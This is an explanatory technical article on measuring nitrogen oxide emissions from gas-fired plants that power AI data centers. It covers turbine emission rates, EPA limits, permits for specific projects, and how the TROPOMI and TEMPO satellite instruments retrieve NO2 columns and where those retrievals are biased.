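# Detecting individual gas-fired power plants from satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide

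## Why would a computing campus's power plant show up in nitrogen dioxide?

Gas-fired power plants release nitrogen oxides, and satellites can map one of them, nitrogen dioxide (NO2). If a source is strong enough, the maps show a plume of raised NO2 downwind of it. Researchers can use the plume and the wind speed to estimate how much the source emits, without access to the site or help from the operator.

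Satellites have mapped NO2 since the 1990s, but for most of that time too coarsely to pick out a single power plant (Varon, Jervis and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying NOx point sources with Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite observations*). Newer instruments are sharper. TROPOMI, launched in October 2017 (ESA, *Sentinel-5P* mission page), covers the globe daily, and NASA's TEMPO covers most of North America every daylight hour. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO to make the first satellite estimate of NOx emissions from a plant that powers an AI data center, in Southaven, Mississippi. It is less clear whether other plants of this kind, many of them smaller or cleaner, would also be detectable.

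### Captive plants

A captive plant is a power plant that serves one customer, here a computing campus, from on or near the customer's site. The data center industry usually calls such plants "behind-the-meter". Refineries and paper mills have long made their own electricity, but until about 2024 data centers mostly bought theirs from the grid and kept generators only for emergencies.

Developers are building power plants at computing campuses because the wait for a grid connection has grown. It can now take seven years in the busiest part of Virginia, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by Thomas, the head of Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10–12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a 200 MW campus that opens two years early earns an extra $4–5 billion, so its developer will accept a rather inefficient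 generator. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also attributes these projects to slow connections, and places most of them in the United States. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that many developers plan to run their plants only until the grid link is ready, but BloombergNEF suspects that the economics will keep a good number running long after that.

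The hurry also affects which generators developers buy. Utilities favour large combined-cycle plants, which use the heat of a gas turbine's exhaust to drive a steam turbine. Those have long delivery times, so data center developers have turned to generators on truck trailers, small turbines of the type that powers aircraft, and rows of piston engines. Two machines with the same electrical output can emit very different amounts of NO2.

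Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 189 GW of American gas capacity in development to power data centers directly, of which 16.9 GW was under construction. Thomas found only about 2 GW in operation in mid-2026, at sites that ranged from 132 MW in Sterling, Virginia, to nearly 1,500 MW at the two Colossus campuses around Memphis. Thomas (2026) reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that the operating total had nearly doubled by October. All of these figures are nameplate capacity, the maximum output a manufacturer rates a generator to produce. A generator may produce much less than that in a given hour, and its NOx comes only from the fuel it burns.

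Many power plants on the American grid have a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS), an instrument that measures NOx in the exhaust stack, and the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the readings. Where these records exist, satellites aren't needed to learn what a plant emits, and researchers use the records to check their satellite estimates. Gauld and colleagues warn that private plants at data centers may operate with "potentially limited emissions transparency and oversight". People who live near these plants have reason to want emissions data because NO2 harms health directly and helps form ozone and fine particles. Rives (2026) reports in *Air pollution from data center power projects is a rising concern* that advocacy groups are already contesting the air permit of the 4.4 GW Homer City project in Pennsylvania.

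### From flame to nitrogen dioxide

Natural gas contains almost no nitrogen, so the nitrogen in the exhaust comes from the air, which is 78% nitrogen gas. At ordinary temperatures this gas is nearly inert because a very strong bond holds its two atoms together. In a flame hotter than roughly 1,500 °C, free oxygen atoms start to break that bond. An oxygen atom combines with one atom of a nitrogen molecule to form nitric oxide (NO), freeing the other nitrogen atom. That atom reacts with an oxygen molecule to form a second NO and another free oxygen atom, which can start the cycle again.

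The rate of this reaction rises steeply with temperature, so fuel use alone isn't enough to calculate a plant's nitrogen oxide emissions. It is enough for carbon dioxide, because nearly all the carbon in the gas leaves the stack as CO2, whatever machine burns it. Nitrogen oxide emissions also depend on how hot the flame burns, how evenly the air mixes with the gas, and whether the operator treats the exhaust. The most common treatment is selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

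An untreated stack emits mostly NO, which the mapping satellites do not measure. In the outside air, NO reacts with ozone to form NO2. Sunlight then splits some of the NO2 back into NO and a free oxygen atom, which joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone again. By day, these reactions reach a balance within minutes, so chemists treat NO and NO2 as one family, NOx, and track the total. Gauld and colleagues assume 1.38 molecules of NOx for each molecule of NO2 at this balance, which makes NO2 a little over 70% of the total.

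Near the stack, NO and NO2 have not yet reached balance. A strong source emits more NO than the nearby ozone can convert to NO2, and the rest converts only as the plume mixes with fresh air. An NO2 map can therefore understate a plant's emissions where the exhaust is thickest, and the most useful part of the plume is some distance downwind.

In daylight, NOx leaves the air when NO2 reacts with the hydroxyl radical (OH), a short-lived fragment of water vapour that sunlight helps to create. The reaction produces nitric acid, which rain and surfaces remove. NO2 lasts longer in winter because there is less sunlight to create OH. Its lifetime is the time in which the amount falls to about 37% of what it was, so some NO2 survives well beyond it. *TROPOMI NO2 in the United States* puts this lifetime at 2 to 5 hours in summer daytime and 12 to 24 hours in winter. *Quantification of nitrogen oxides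 emissions from build-up of pollution over Paris* gives a range of 1 to 12 hours for NOx as a whole.

In a wind of 5 metres per second, air travels 36 km in two hours and 90 km in five. A summer plume has mostly faded by then. If NOx has a lifetime of four hours, a plant that emits a steady 400 kg an hour never has more than about 1.6 tonnes of it in the air, however many years the plant runs. Nearly all of that NOx is within a day's drive of the stack, and most of it is much closer.

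### What the satellite measures

The instruments measure sunlight that has passed down through the atmosphere and been reflected back to orbit by the ground or the air. NO2 absorbs particular wavelengths of that light, so the more NO2 there is along the path, the less light at those wavelengths reaches the instrument. Because the method needs sunlight and cloud hides the air beneath it, satellite emission estimates cover only daytime hours with little or no cloud. This is less of a limitation for a plant that powers a computing campus around the clock than for one that starts up only for the evening peak.

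The result is a column density, the number of NO2 molecules above each square centimetre of ground. Typical values over populated areas are a few times 10¹⁵. Column density alone doesn't determine the concentration people breathe at ground level, because the same number of molecules can sit in a thin layer near the surface or spread through a kilometre or two of air.

Some of those molecules would be there without the plant. They make up the regional background, which comes from traffic, cities, industry and soil bacteria, and, higher in the atmosphere, from lightning and long-distance transport. *Evaluating Sentinel-5P TROPOMI tropospheric NO2 column densities with airborne and Pandora spectrometers* describes the distribution of nitrogen dioxide near human sources as highly uneven and attributes this to the gas's short lifetime. The unevenness makes the background harder to subtract, because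 streaks and patches in it can resemble a weak plume or lie on top of one.

Even so, NO2 has a great advantage over CO2, although the same stack emits far more CO2. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Carbon dioxide emission plumes from a large power station detected from space* explains that short-lived gases such as NO2 have a much smaller background than the large one for CO2.

A plant that generates 400 MW and emits 400 kg of NOx an hour would add about 2 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre in a plume 10 km across, with the wind at 5 metres per second. This estimate assumes that chemical losses are still small and takes the NO2 share of NOx from Gauld and colleagues. Around the Southaven site, on the edge of Memphis, the mean column before the turbines started was 2.2 × 10¹⁵, so such a plume would nearly double the NO2 overhead.

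The same plant, if it burns gas in simple turbines, emits roughly 200 tonnes of CO2 an hour, 500 times the mass of its NOx. In the same wind and over the same width, that adds about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ molecules of CO2 above each square centimetre of ground. But CO2 builds up and mixes around the globe, so the same column already holds about 9 × 10²¹ molecules, and the plant raises that by one part in 6,000. Natural variation from place to place can easily be larger, so researchers often use NO2 maps to decide where to look for CO2 plumes.

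The example's assumptions favor a strong NO2 signal. Doubling the wind speed would halve the added NO2 column, and a plant with good exhaust treatment might emit a tenth as much NOx or less, while emitting about the same amount of CO2.

### Emission rates and megawatts

An emission rate is the mass of NOx that a source releases per unit of time. Researchers and regulators calculate that mass as if every molecule were NO2, whatever mixture leaves the stack. NO2 is about 1.5 times as heavy as NO, so they record 1 kg of NO as about 1.5 kg of NOx. This convention is convenient because the mixture keeps changing after it leaves the stack, while the total number of NO and NO2 molecules changes only slowly.

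Satellite papers tend to give rates in kilograms per second, inventories in kilotonnes per year, and American permits in pounds per hour or short tons per year. Kilograms per hour is a convenient unit for comparing them. One kilogram per hour is 2.2 pounds per hour, or 8.8 tonnes (9.7 short tons) a year if the source runs continuously.

To get from there to the size of a plant takes one more number, the emission intensity: the grams of NOx that a plant releases for each kilowatt-hour it generates. The units happen to cancel neatly:

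emission rate (kg/h) = electrical output (MW) × emission intensity (g/kWh)

At 1 g/kWh, a plant's emission rate in kilograms per hour equals its output in megawatts. The table applies the formula to two emission rates that recur in work on the detection limit, the smallest emission rate a given method can distinguish from noise. The two intensities are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

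| Rate in kg/s | Rate in kg/h | Kilotonnes per year | Output at 1 g/kWh | Output at 0.1 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 396 | 3.5 | 396 MW | 3,960 MW |
| 0.03 | 108 | 0.95 | 108 MW | 1,080 MW |

The annual figures assume that the source runs at the same rate all year. The outputs are the power the plant actually generates, which may be well below its nameplate capacity.

With a tenfold drop in emission intensity, the smallest plant a satellite can detect goes from mid-sized to larger than almost any on the American grid. A detection limit is therefore better stated as the amount of NOx a plant must emit to be seen than as a capacity in megawatts. That amount depends on the instrument, the wind, the season, nearby sources and the number of images averaged. Whether a captive plant emits that much depends on which machines its owner could get, how hard they run and whether they have a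 catalyst.

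## How much NOx does a gas-fired plant emit per megawatt?

A gas turbine with no NOx controls emits about 1.5 g of NOx for each kilowatt-hour it generates. With the best modern controls, it emits about 0.03 g. A plant producing 100 MW might therefore emit anywhere from 3 to 145 kg an hour. Most of the difference comes from the burner and the catalyst, and a smaller part from how efficiently the turbine turns gas into electricity.

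### What happens in the burner and the exhaust

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes average emission rates for common types of equipment. Its chapter on turbines, *Stationary Gas Turbines* (2000), explains that NOx formation in a flame increases exponentially with temperature but only linearly with time. A few very hot pockets can therefore produce most of a turbine's NOx, even if the rest of the flame is fairly cool.

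A turbine takes in far more air than it needs to burn its fuel, because its blades could not survive the full heat of the flame. In older burners, gas and air mix and burn in the same place. The gas burns where it meets just enough air to consume it, which is also where the flame is hottest. Most of the surplus air joins further downstream and cools the mixture before it reaches the blades, but by then the NOx has formed. EPA's average for these turbines without controls is 0.32 lb of NOx per million Btu of gas. (The British thermal unit, or Btu, is the usual American measure of the heat in fuel, and a million Btu is 293 kWh of heat.)

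One way to reduce NOx is to spray water or steam into the flame, usually in an amount that weighs less than the fuel. The water absorbs heat and lowers the peak temperature. EPA puts the reduction at 60% or more, depending on the starting level, and average emissions with injection at 0.13 lb of NOx per million Btu of fuel. Injection lowers the turbine's efficiency by 2–3%, but the extra mass flowing through the turbine raises its output by 5–6%.

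Lean premixed burners, which manufacturers call "dry low-NOx", limit NOx without water. They mix the fuel with surplus air before it burns, so the flame has few pockets where fuel and air are in the proportion that burns hottest. The combustion gas that reaches the turbine blades can be as hot as before. EPA's average for these burners in 2000 was 0.099 lb of NOx per million Btu, but it was based on weak data, and many current burners emit considerably less.

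Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) treats the exhaust after combustion and typically removes 65–90% of its NOx, according to EPA. The catalyst usually needs exhaust between 450 and 850 °F (about 230–450 °C). The reaction is too slow in cooler exhaust, and in hotter exhaust the NOx and ammonia pass through unreacted.

### Turbines, trailers and piston engines

A simple-cycle turbine releases its exhaust heat unused and converts 15–42% of the fuel's energy into work. A combined-cycle plant recovers much of that heat and reaches 38–60%. It burns less gas per kilowatt-hour, so it emits less NOx even with an identical burner. It is also easier to fit with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), because the catalyst can sit partway along the steam boiler, where the exhaust has cooled to a suitable temperature. Simple-cycle exhaust is often too hot, so the plant must mix in cool air or use a catalyst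 that tolerates the heat.

Utilities have mostly used simple-cycle turbines for short periods of high demand, but some data center developers intend to use them as their main power supply. Amazon has acquired a very large off-grid plant in Texas that will have only simple-cycle turbines, according to SEJ's *The Real Reason Data Center Gas Power Plants Are So Dirty* (2026).

Trailer-mounted generators are usually simple-cycle turbines too, often derived from aircraft engines and rated at about 25–35 MW. Mounting a turbine on a trailer doesn't change how it burns gas, but a catalyst is large and heavy, and a developer in a hurry may run the turbines before installing one.

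Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, like a truck engine, and produce a few megawatts each, so a large campus needs hundreds. Modern "lean-burn" models limit NOx by using surplus air in the cylinder, much as lean premixed turbines do. Without a catalyst, they typically emit around 0.7 g of NOx per kWh. Their exhaust is at a good temperature for SCR, which can bring their emissions down to about those of a well-controlled turbine.

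### From parts per million to grams per kilowatt-hour

American permits usually limit the concentration of NOx in dry exhaust, in parts per million (ppm) "at 15% oxygen". Regulators convert the measured concentration to what it would be if the exhaust contained 15% oxygen, which is close to the actual level in turbine exhaust. Otherwise, an operator could meet any limit by diluting the exhaust with fresh air.

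Each ppm of NOx in the exhaust, measured dry at 15% oxygen, corresponds to 0.0037 lb of NOx per million Btu of gas burned. Burning a million Btu of natural gas with exactly enough air produces about 8,710 cubic feet of dry exhaust. Air is 20.9% oxygen, so diluting that exhaust to 15% oxygen multiplies its volume by 20.9 / (20.9 − 15), or 3.54, which gives about 30,900 cubic feet. At 1 ppm, a cubic foot holds 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ lb of NOx, counted as NO2, so the full volume holds 0.0037 lb.

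The remaining step needs the plant's heat rate, the Btu of fuel it burns for each kilowatt-hour:

emission intensity (g/kWh) = ppm × 0.0037 × (heat rate ÷ 1,000,000) × 454

The factor of 454 converts pounds to grams. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu/kWh, or 34% efficiency, a limit of 25 ppm corresponds to 0.42 g/kWh and a limit of 2 ppm to 0.03 g/kWh.

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) equates a NOx limit of 25 ppm with 0.092 lb per million Btu, 15 ppm with 0.055 and 5 ppm with 0.018. Per unit of electricity, 25 ppm corresponds to 0.38 g/kWh for a large, efficient turbine but 0.64 g/kWh for a very small one. Two plants can therefore meet the same ppm limit while one emits nearly 70% more NOx for the same output.

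Manufacturers often quote heat rates on a "lower heating value" basis, which leaves out the heat in the exhaust's water vapour. EPA's figures include it. Combining such a heat rate with EPA's figures understates a plant's NOx emissions by about 10%.

The table below applies the formula to simple-cycle turbines at 10,000 Btu/kWh. The rows for uncontrolled turbines and water injection use EPA's averages from 2000.

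| Control | ppm at 15% oxygen | g/kWh | 50 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 1.45 | 73 kg/h | 145 kg/h | 435 kg/h | 1,450 kg/h |
| Water injection | 35 | 0.59 | 29 kg/h | 59 kg/h | 177 kg/h | 590 kg/h |
| Low-NOx burner, ordinary | 25 | 0.42 | 21 kg/h | 42 kg/h | 125 kg/h | 417 kg/h |
| Low-NOx burner, very good | 9 | 0.15 | 7.5 kg/h | 15 kg/h | 45 kg/h | 150 kg/h |
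| SCR | 2 | 0.033 | 1.7 kg/h | 3.3 kg/h | 10 kg/h | 33 kg/h |

The megawatts here are actual output, not nameplate capacity. Every emission rate would be 35% lower for a combined-cycle plant with a heat rate of 6,500 Btu/kWh instead of 10,000, so 1,000 MW with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) would emit about 22 kg of NOx an hour.

About 74 MW of uncontrolled turbines emit 108 kg of NOx an hour, a rate that recurs in work on detection limits. Reaching the same rate takes about 260 MW of turbines emitting at 25 ppm, or more than 3,200 MW of turbines with SCR emitting at 2 ppm.

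### What federal rules require

EPA revised its national NOx limits for new turbines in January 2026. The limits apply to turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024, and depend on a turbine's size and how heavily it is used. EPA measures size by fuel input. For a turbine that burns 10,000 Btu per kWh, the thresholds of 50 million and 850 million Btu an hour correspond to about 5 MW and 85 MW. Use is the fuel a turbine burns over 12 months as a share of what it would burn at its full rating.

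| New gas-fired turbine | Use | Limit | EPA's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 85 MW | Above 45% | 5 ppm | 0.054 g/kWh |
| Above about 85 MW, efficiency 38% or more | 45% or less | 25 ppm | 0.38 g/kWh |
| Above about 85 MW, efficiency below 38% | 45% or less | 9 ppm | 0.17 g/kWh |
| About 5–85 MW | Above 45% | 15 ppm | 0.20 g/kWh |
| About 5–85 MW | 45% or less | 25 ppm | 0.54 g/kWh |
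| Up to about 5 MW | Any | 25 ppm | 0.64 g/kWh |
| Temporary, up to about 85 MW | Up to 24 months | 25 ppm | None given |

Only the 5 ppm limit is based on SCR. After reviewing costs, EPA decided not to base limits on SCR for turbines below the 850 million Btu threshold or for those that run at 45% or less. For the smaller turbines, it relied on what burners alone can achieve. Manufacturers generally guarantee 25 ppm for the smallest turbines and 15 ppm for somewhat larger ones.

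Because the limits apply to each turbine separately, a campus can reach a gigawatt without any of its turbines being subject to the strictest limit. Thirty turbines of 34 MW, running constantly at 15 ppm and 10,000 Btu/kWh, would emit about 250 kg an hour. A combined-cycle plant of the same total output that just met the 5 ppm limit would emit about 55 kg an hour. If the thirty turbines counted as temporary, they could emit about 425 kg an hour.

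Temporary turbines also get lighter monitoring. According to EPA's fact sheet on the rule, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), the owner must keep proof that the manufacturer certified the machine at 25 ppm, and older machines need a performance test from the past five years, but owners don't have to test annually. A turbine kept on site for more than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period, and the owner can't reset the limit by swapping in another temporary turbine. The rule exempts portable turbines that qualify as "nonroad engines", a category with its own standards. Outside measurements would be especially useful for these machines because their owners have to measure so little.

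The federal limits are a minimum. Most large plants also need a construction permit, and the permit often sets a much lower limit.

### What data center plants have permission to emit

A permit or application usually gives a plant's "potential to emit" in short tons a year. This upper estimate assumes that the plant runs as much as its permit allows with its controls working. Dividing it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average hourly rate. A plant that runs for only part of the year may emit more than that average while running, and some plants break their limits.

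The Homer City project in Pennsylvania is a very large plant with low permitted NOx emissions for its size. *Plan Approval No. 32-00457A* (Haley, 2025), a state engineer's review of the project, limits each of its seven combined-cycle turbines to 141 tons a year. Ten smaller simple-cycle turbines, of a model designed to be moved on trailers, have a limit of 13.3 tons each. All seventeen turbines have SCR. Together they may emit 1,120 tons a year, or 116 kg an hour, from a plant of 4,678 MW. The simple-cycle turbines must also meet a limit of 2.5 ppm, a tenth of the federal limit for temporary turbines.

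An application for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers five simple-cycle turbines of 34.1 MW each, with SCR. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* gives proposed NOx emissions of 78 tons a year, or 8 kg an hour. If that total covers only these turbines, they would emit about 0.047 g/kWh. The total includes up to 200 hours a year on diesel for each turbine, which raises the average. Another summary from the commission gives 760 tons a year, or 79 kg an hour, for additional generators at the campus, but not their capacity.

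Actual emissions at Abilene may be far lower. Cleanview quotes the developer, Crusoe, as saying the campus gets its power primarily from the grid. However, Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants* reports that existing permits let the turbines run continuously.

VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site power, has applied to build a gas-engine plant with SCR for a nearby data center. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality summary lists 570 tons of NOx a year (59 kg an hour) and 10.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, but not the plant's output. Gas engines emit roughly half a short ton of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, or somewhat more if one counts the methane that escapes unburned. That implies an average output of 2.0–2.4 GW and only 0.024–0.03 g of NOx per kilowatt-hour. This is very low for piston engines, and the catalysts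 would have to work well all the time to achieve it.

No comparable filing exists for Stratos, a campus proposed for Box Elder County, Utah. The Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* says the state's air regulator had received no notice of intent, the document that begins the permit process. The available numbers come from opponents and advocacy groups. Utah Clean Energy's *Estimated Emissions and Water Consumption from the Proposed Stratos Data Center* estimates NOx emissions at 1,857 tons a year if combined-cycle turbines supply the full 9 GW. Utah Physicians for Healthy Environment's *Box Elder County is Facing One of the Worst Proposals* (2026) gives an upper figure of 12,000 tons for a plant that uses piston engines, from the same group's estimates. News From The States reports that the developer has since halved the project, so both figures are probably too high.

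| Plant | Basis | Output | NOx, short tons a year | Average kg/h | g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homer City | Permit | 4,678 MW | 1,120 | 116 | 0.025 |
| Abilene, five turbines | Application | 171 MW | 78 | 8 | 0.047 |
| Abilene, additional generators | Application | Not stated | 760 | 79 | Unknown |
| VoltaGrid, near Abilene | Application | 2,000–2,400 MW, inferred | 570 | 59 | 0.024–0.03 |
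| Stratos, combined-cycle | Outside estimate | 9,000 MW | 1,857 | 192 | 0.021 |
| Stratos, piston engines | Outside estimate | 9,000 MW | 12,000 | 1,243 | 0.14 |

These plants are not unusual among current proposals. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 planned gas plants for data centers, using permit documents where they existed and its own estimates elsewhere. Together the plants would have a capacity of 143 GW and emit 44,281 tons of NOx a year, which works out at 0.032 g/kWh, about what SCR at 2 ppm would give. The average plant would have a capacity of 1.9 GW and emit 62 kg an hour. By these figures, most of the planned plants would be large but emit little NOx for their size. The plants that emit the most for their size are likely to be those that run before their catalysts are installed, or without any.

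### When emissions exceed the steady rate

SCR does little until the exhaust has warmed the catalyst. The burner also emits more NOx during a start. A lean flame is hard to keep alight at low power, so the turbine's controls send more of the fuel to a small pilot flame, which burns hotter and makes more NOx.

Haley gives separate start-up limits for Homer City. Each combined-cycle turbine may emit up to 200 lb (91 kg) of NOx during a cold start, which takes place at least 72 hours after shutdown and may last up to 70 minutes. The turbine's annual limit allows the same amount over six average hours. During a hot start, within eight hours of shutdown, the turbine may emit up to 110 lb (50 kg) in half an hour. The smaller simple-cycle turbines may emit up to 14.4 lb per start, compared with 2.79 lb in an hour of normal running. A plant that runs around the clock rarely starts its turbines, so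 start-ups hardly affect its annual total, but one could matter a lot in a single satellite image.

Part load can last much longer than a start. In an old turbine without premixing, the flame is cooler at lower power and makes less NOx. A lean premixed turbine may make more, because it relies more on its pilot flame. Any turbine burns more gas per kilowatt-hour at part load. A campus without a grid connection may run more machines than it needs, each well below full power, so that the others can take over if one fails.

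Federal limits are much looser below 70% of full load, where EPA permits 96 ppm for turbines above 30 MW and 150 ppm for smaller ones. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu/kWh, those limits equal 1.6 and 2.5 g/kWh, both higher than EPA's average for uncontrolled turbines at high load. A turbine with a working catalyst would normally emit far less than the limits allow. The same limits apply in air colder than 0 °F (−18 °C) and while technicians tune the turbine.

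New plants also go through a period of testing and adjustment. At Homer City, each combined-cycle turbine may run for 714 hours, about a month, before the operator certifies the stack monitors. Haley says short-term emissions may exceed the normal limits during this period, though they still count toward the annual total. A plant too clean to detect in normal operation might therefore be detectable in its first months.

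## How does an instrument turn sunlight into a nitrogen dioxide column?

TROPOMI and TEMPO record the brightness of sunlight at hundreds of wavelengths after it has travelled through the air. Software then estimates how much NO2 the light passed through, subtracts the share in the stratosphere and converts the rest into a vertical column. Averaging many of these calculations, called retrievals, reduces their random error but not their bias. Over the plume of a single power plant, the bias usually makes the plant's emissions look lower than they are.

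### Fitting the spectrum

Both instruments are spectrometers. Light enters through a narrow slit, and a grating spreads it by wavelength across a detector. TEMPO's slit covers a long strip of ground from north to south, and a mirror moves that strip across North America in about 1,200 steps an hour. At each step the detector adds up about 21 exposures of 0.12 seconds each, according to the design in *Tropospheric Emissions* (Zoogman, Liu and Suleiman, 2017). TROPOMI doesn't need a scanning mirror because its orbit carries it over the ground.

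The instruments also measure sunlight directly, through a diffuser. Dividing the light from the Earth by the light from the sun removes most of the structure in the sun's spectrum and leaves the effect of the air and the ground.

Air molecules, haze and soil change the brightness smoothly from one wavelength to the next. NO2 absorbs violet and blue light unevenly, with many narrow peaks and dips between about 400 and 500 nanometres. Differential optical absorption spectroscopy (DOAS) uses this contrast. In simplified form, the software fits this equation to the whole spectrum at once:

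ln(I₀ / I) = σ(NO2) × S(NO2) + σ(O3) × S(O3) + … + P

Here I₀ is the sunlight before it enters the atmosphere and I is the light that reaches the instrument. Each σ is a gas's absorption per molecule at a given wavelength, measured in the laboratory. P is a smooth curve that accounts for the effects of scattering and the ground. The software finds the amounts S that best reproduce the measured peaks and dips. S(NO2) is the slant column, the number of NO2 molecules per square centimetre along the light's actual path.

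The absorption is very weak. The plant in the earlier example, which emits 400 kg of NOx an hour, adds about 2 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre in a plume 10 km across with a wind of 5 metres per second. That much NO2 dims blue light by about 0.1%, and the peaks and dips in the absorption are only a fraction of that. Imagers with much finer pixels, such as Landsat and EMIT, record the spectrum too coarsely to resolve these narrow features, so they need far more NO2 to detect a plume.

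### The random error of one pixel

The slant column in a single TROPOMI pixel has a random error of roughly 5–6 × 10¹⁴ molecules per square centimetre. Most of this error occurs because photons arrive at random, so the measured brightness fluctuates even over an unchanging scene.

A rough calculation gives about the same figure. Suppose the brightness at each wavelength is uncertain by one part in 1,000 and the fit uses 300 wavelengths. Combining the measurements reduces the uncertainty by a factor of the square root of 300, to about 6 parts in 100,000. The uneven part of NO2's absorption is around 10⁻¹⁹ square centimetres per molecule, so the remaining uncertainty corresponds to about 6 × 10¹⁴ molecules per square centimetre.

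The example plume adds about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ molecules/cm² to the slant column, a little over three times the random error. In the same wind and over the same width, a plant emitting about 120 kg an hour would add only the random error of one pixel. A plant emits that much when it generates 120 MW at 1 g/kWh, or 1,200 MW at 0.1 g/kWh. The actual detection limit could be lower, because a plume covers many pixels and researchers can average many images, or higher, because real backgrounds are much patchier than random noise.

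Smaller pixels give a sharper picture but collect less light. During TROPOMI's first months in orbit, operators briefly ran it in a "zoom mode" with pixels of 2.4 by 1.8 km, about a sixth of the area of its normal pixels at the time. *Detailed mapping of NO2 pollution sources with the TROPOMI instrument* (Leune, 2019) found that these images showed more detail around pollution sources but had more noise. Averaging four pixels, or four images of the same pixel, halves the random error.

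Other errors look like noise but don't average out so readily. Small differences between neighbouring parts of a detector leave stripes across the image, and a stripe aligned with the wind can resemble a plume. Patchy cloud lights the slit unevenly, which distorts the spectrum. Liu, Chance and colleagues (2026) report in *TEMPO Mission Status* that this makes TEMPO's slant columns more uncertain over partly cloudy ground. They expect a planned correction to yield about 25% more high-quality observations. Sentinel-5, a newer European instrument, has a device that evens out the light in the slit. Lindstrot (2026), in *Copernicus Sentinel-5/UVNS*, credits it with helping to keep noise low.

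### Removing the stratosphere

The stratosphere also contains NO2, mostly from the natural breakdown of nitrous oxide. At middle latitudes, it typically contains 2–4 × 10¹⁵ NO2 molecules above each square centimetre of ground, at least as much as the example plume.

Light also crosses the stratosphere twice, on the way down and on the way back up. If the sun is 40° from the vertical and the satellite is directly overhead, the path is 2.3 times as long as a vertical one. A stratospheric column of 3 × 10¹⁵ then contributes 6.9 × 10¹⁵ to the slant column, nearly four times as much as the plume.

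Stratospheric NO2 varies smoothly over hundreds of kilometres. TROPOMI's processor estimates it with TM5, a global atmospheric model that it adjusts to match satellite measurements, mainly over places with little pollution. It then subtracts the estimate from the slant column. An error at this step shifts the resulting NO2 values across a whole region by nearly the same amount. This affects maps of average pollution but mostly cancels when researchers compare the air downwind of a plant with the air beside or upwind of it.

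### The air mass factor

The last step converts the remaining slant column into a vertical one:

vertical column = slant column ÷ air mass factor

In the stratosphere, the air mass factor depends almost entirely on the angles of the sun and the satellite. Lower down, it also depends on the height of the NO2. Much of the blue light that reaches the satellite was scattered back before it got to the lowest kilometre of air. A molecule near the ground therefore absorbs less of the light than a molecule 5 km up. The difference is greatest over dark surfaces such as forest and water. Bright desert reflects more light up through the lowest air, which makes NO2 near the ground easier to measure.

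The software has values for the instrument's sensitivity at each height but no measurement of how the NO2 is distributed vertically, so it has to assume a profile. For TROPOMI's standard product, the profile comes from the TM5 model, whose cells are 1° on each side. Around Memphis, a cell measures about 111 by 91 km and covers some 500 TROPOMI pixels. The model spreads a power plant's emissions through the whole cell, so at the plume's location its profile has too little NO2 near the ground.

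Suppose, as a simplified example, that the instrument's sensitivity is 0.9 in the lowest kilometre and 2.0 higher up, and that the model puts half the NO2 in each layer. The air mass factor is then their average, 1.45. But if the plume is entirely in the lower layer, the correct factor is 0.9. A plume of 2 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre produces a slant column of 1.8 × 10¹⁵. Dividing by 1.45 gives 1.24 × 10¹⁵, which is 38% too low. Multiplying by 1.61 would correct it.

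The sensitivities in this example are illustrative, but 1.61 is also the average correction in *Improved catalog of NOx point source emissions (version 2)* (Beirle, Borger and colleagues, 2023), a worldwide list of 1,139 strong sources. The spread between sources was 0.32 either way. Beirle and colleagues assumed that all the NO2 a source adds lies 500 metres above the ground. Using 300 metres instead changed the air mass factor by only about 1%. Captive plants often have much shorter stacks than the large power stations behind the 500-metre assumption, but this result suggests that the difference has little effect on the air mass factor.

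In *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants* (2026), Kuhlmann, Koene and colleagues corrected the profile pixel by pixel. They estimated the plume's extra NO2 from the uncorrected image, added it to the model's profile at the heights where power plants typically release their exhaust (mostly a few hundred metres up), and recalculated the air mass factor. In the example they show, this raised the columns at the centre of the plume by 30–40% and left the background unchanged.

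That is less than 61%, but Kuhlmann and colleagues' percentage applies to the whole column, including background, while Beirle and colleagues' factor applies only to the NO2 that the source adds. If the background is half as large as the plume's corrected NO2, multiplying only the plume's share by 1.61 raises the total by about 34%.

Researchers can make these corrections without refitting any spectra, because the TROPOMI files include the instrument's relative sensitivity at each height. TEMPO's files contain similar information, but its profiles come from another model, GEOS-CF, with cells roughly 25 km across. Those cells are still too coarse to resolve a single plume. The resulting bias will differ from TROPOMI's, so a correction factor calculated for one instrument shouldn't be used for the other.

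### Light from beside the plume

A second bias arises because light also travels sideways, while the standard calculation assumes that the air is the same in every horizontal direction. Some of the light measured over a plume has passed through the cleaner air beside it, and some of the light measured in neighbouring pixels has passed through the plume. The calculated amount of NO2 is therefore too low in the pixel over the plume and too high in its neighbours.

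Wagner, Warnach and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Investigation of three-dimensional radiative transfer effects*, a paper on volcanic plumes. For a plume measuring 1 km in each dimension, they found that the NO2 column in the TROPOMI pixel above it could be up to 30% too low. Adding up all the pixels around a source recovers some of the loss, but Beirle and colleagues expect only a slight improvement within their 15 km radius.

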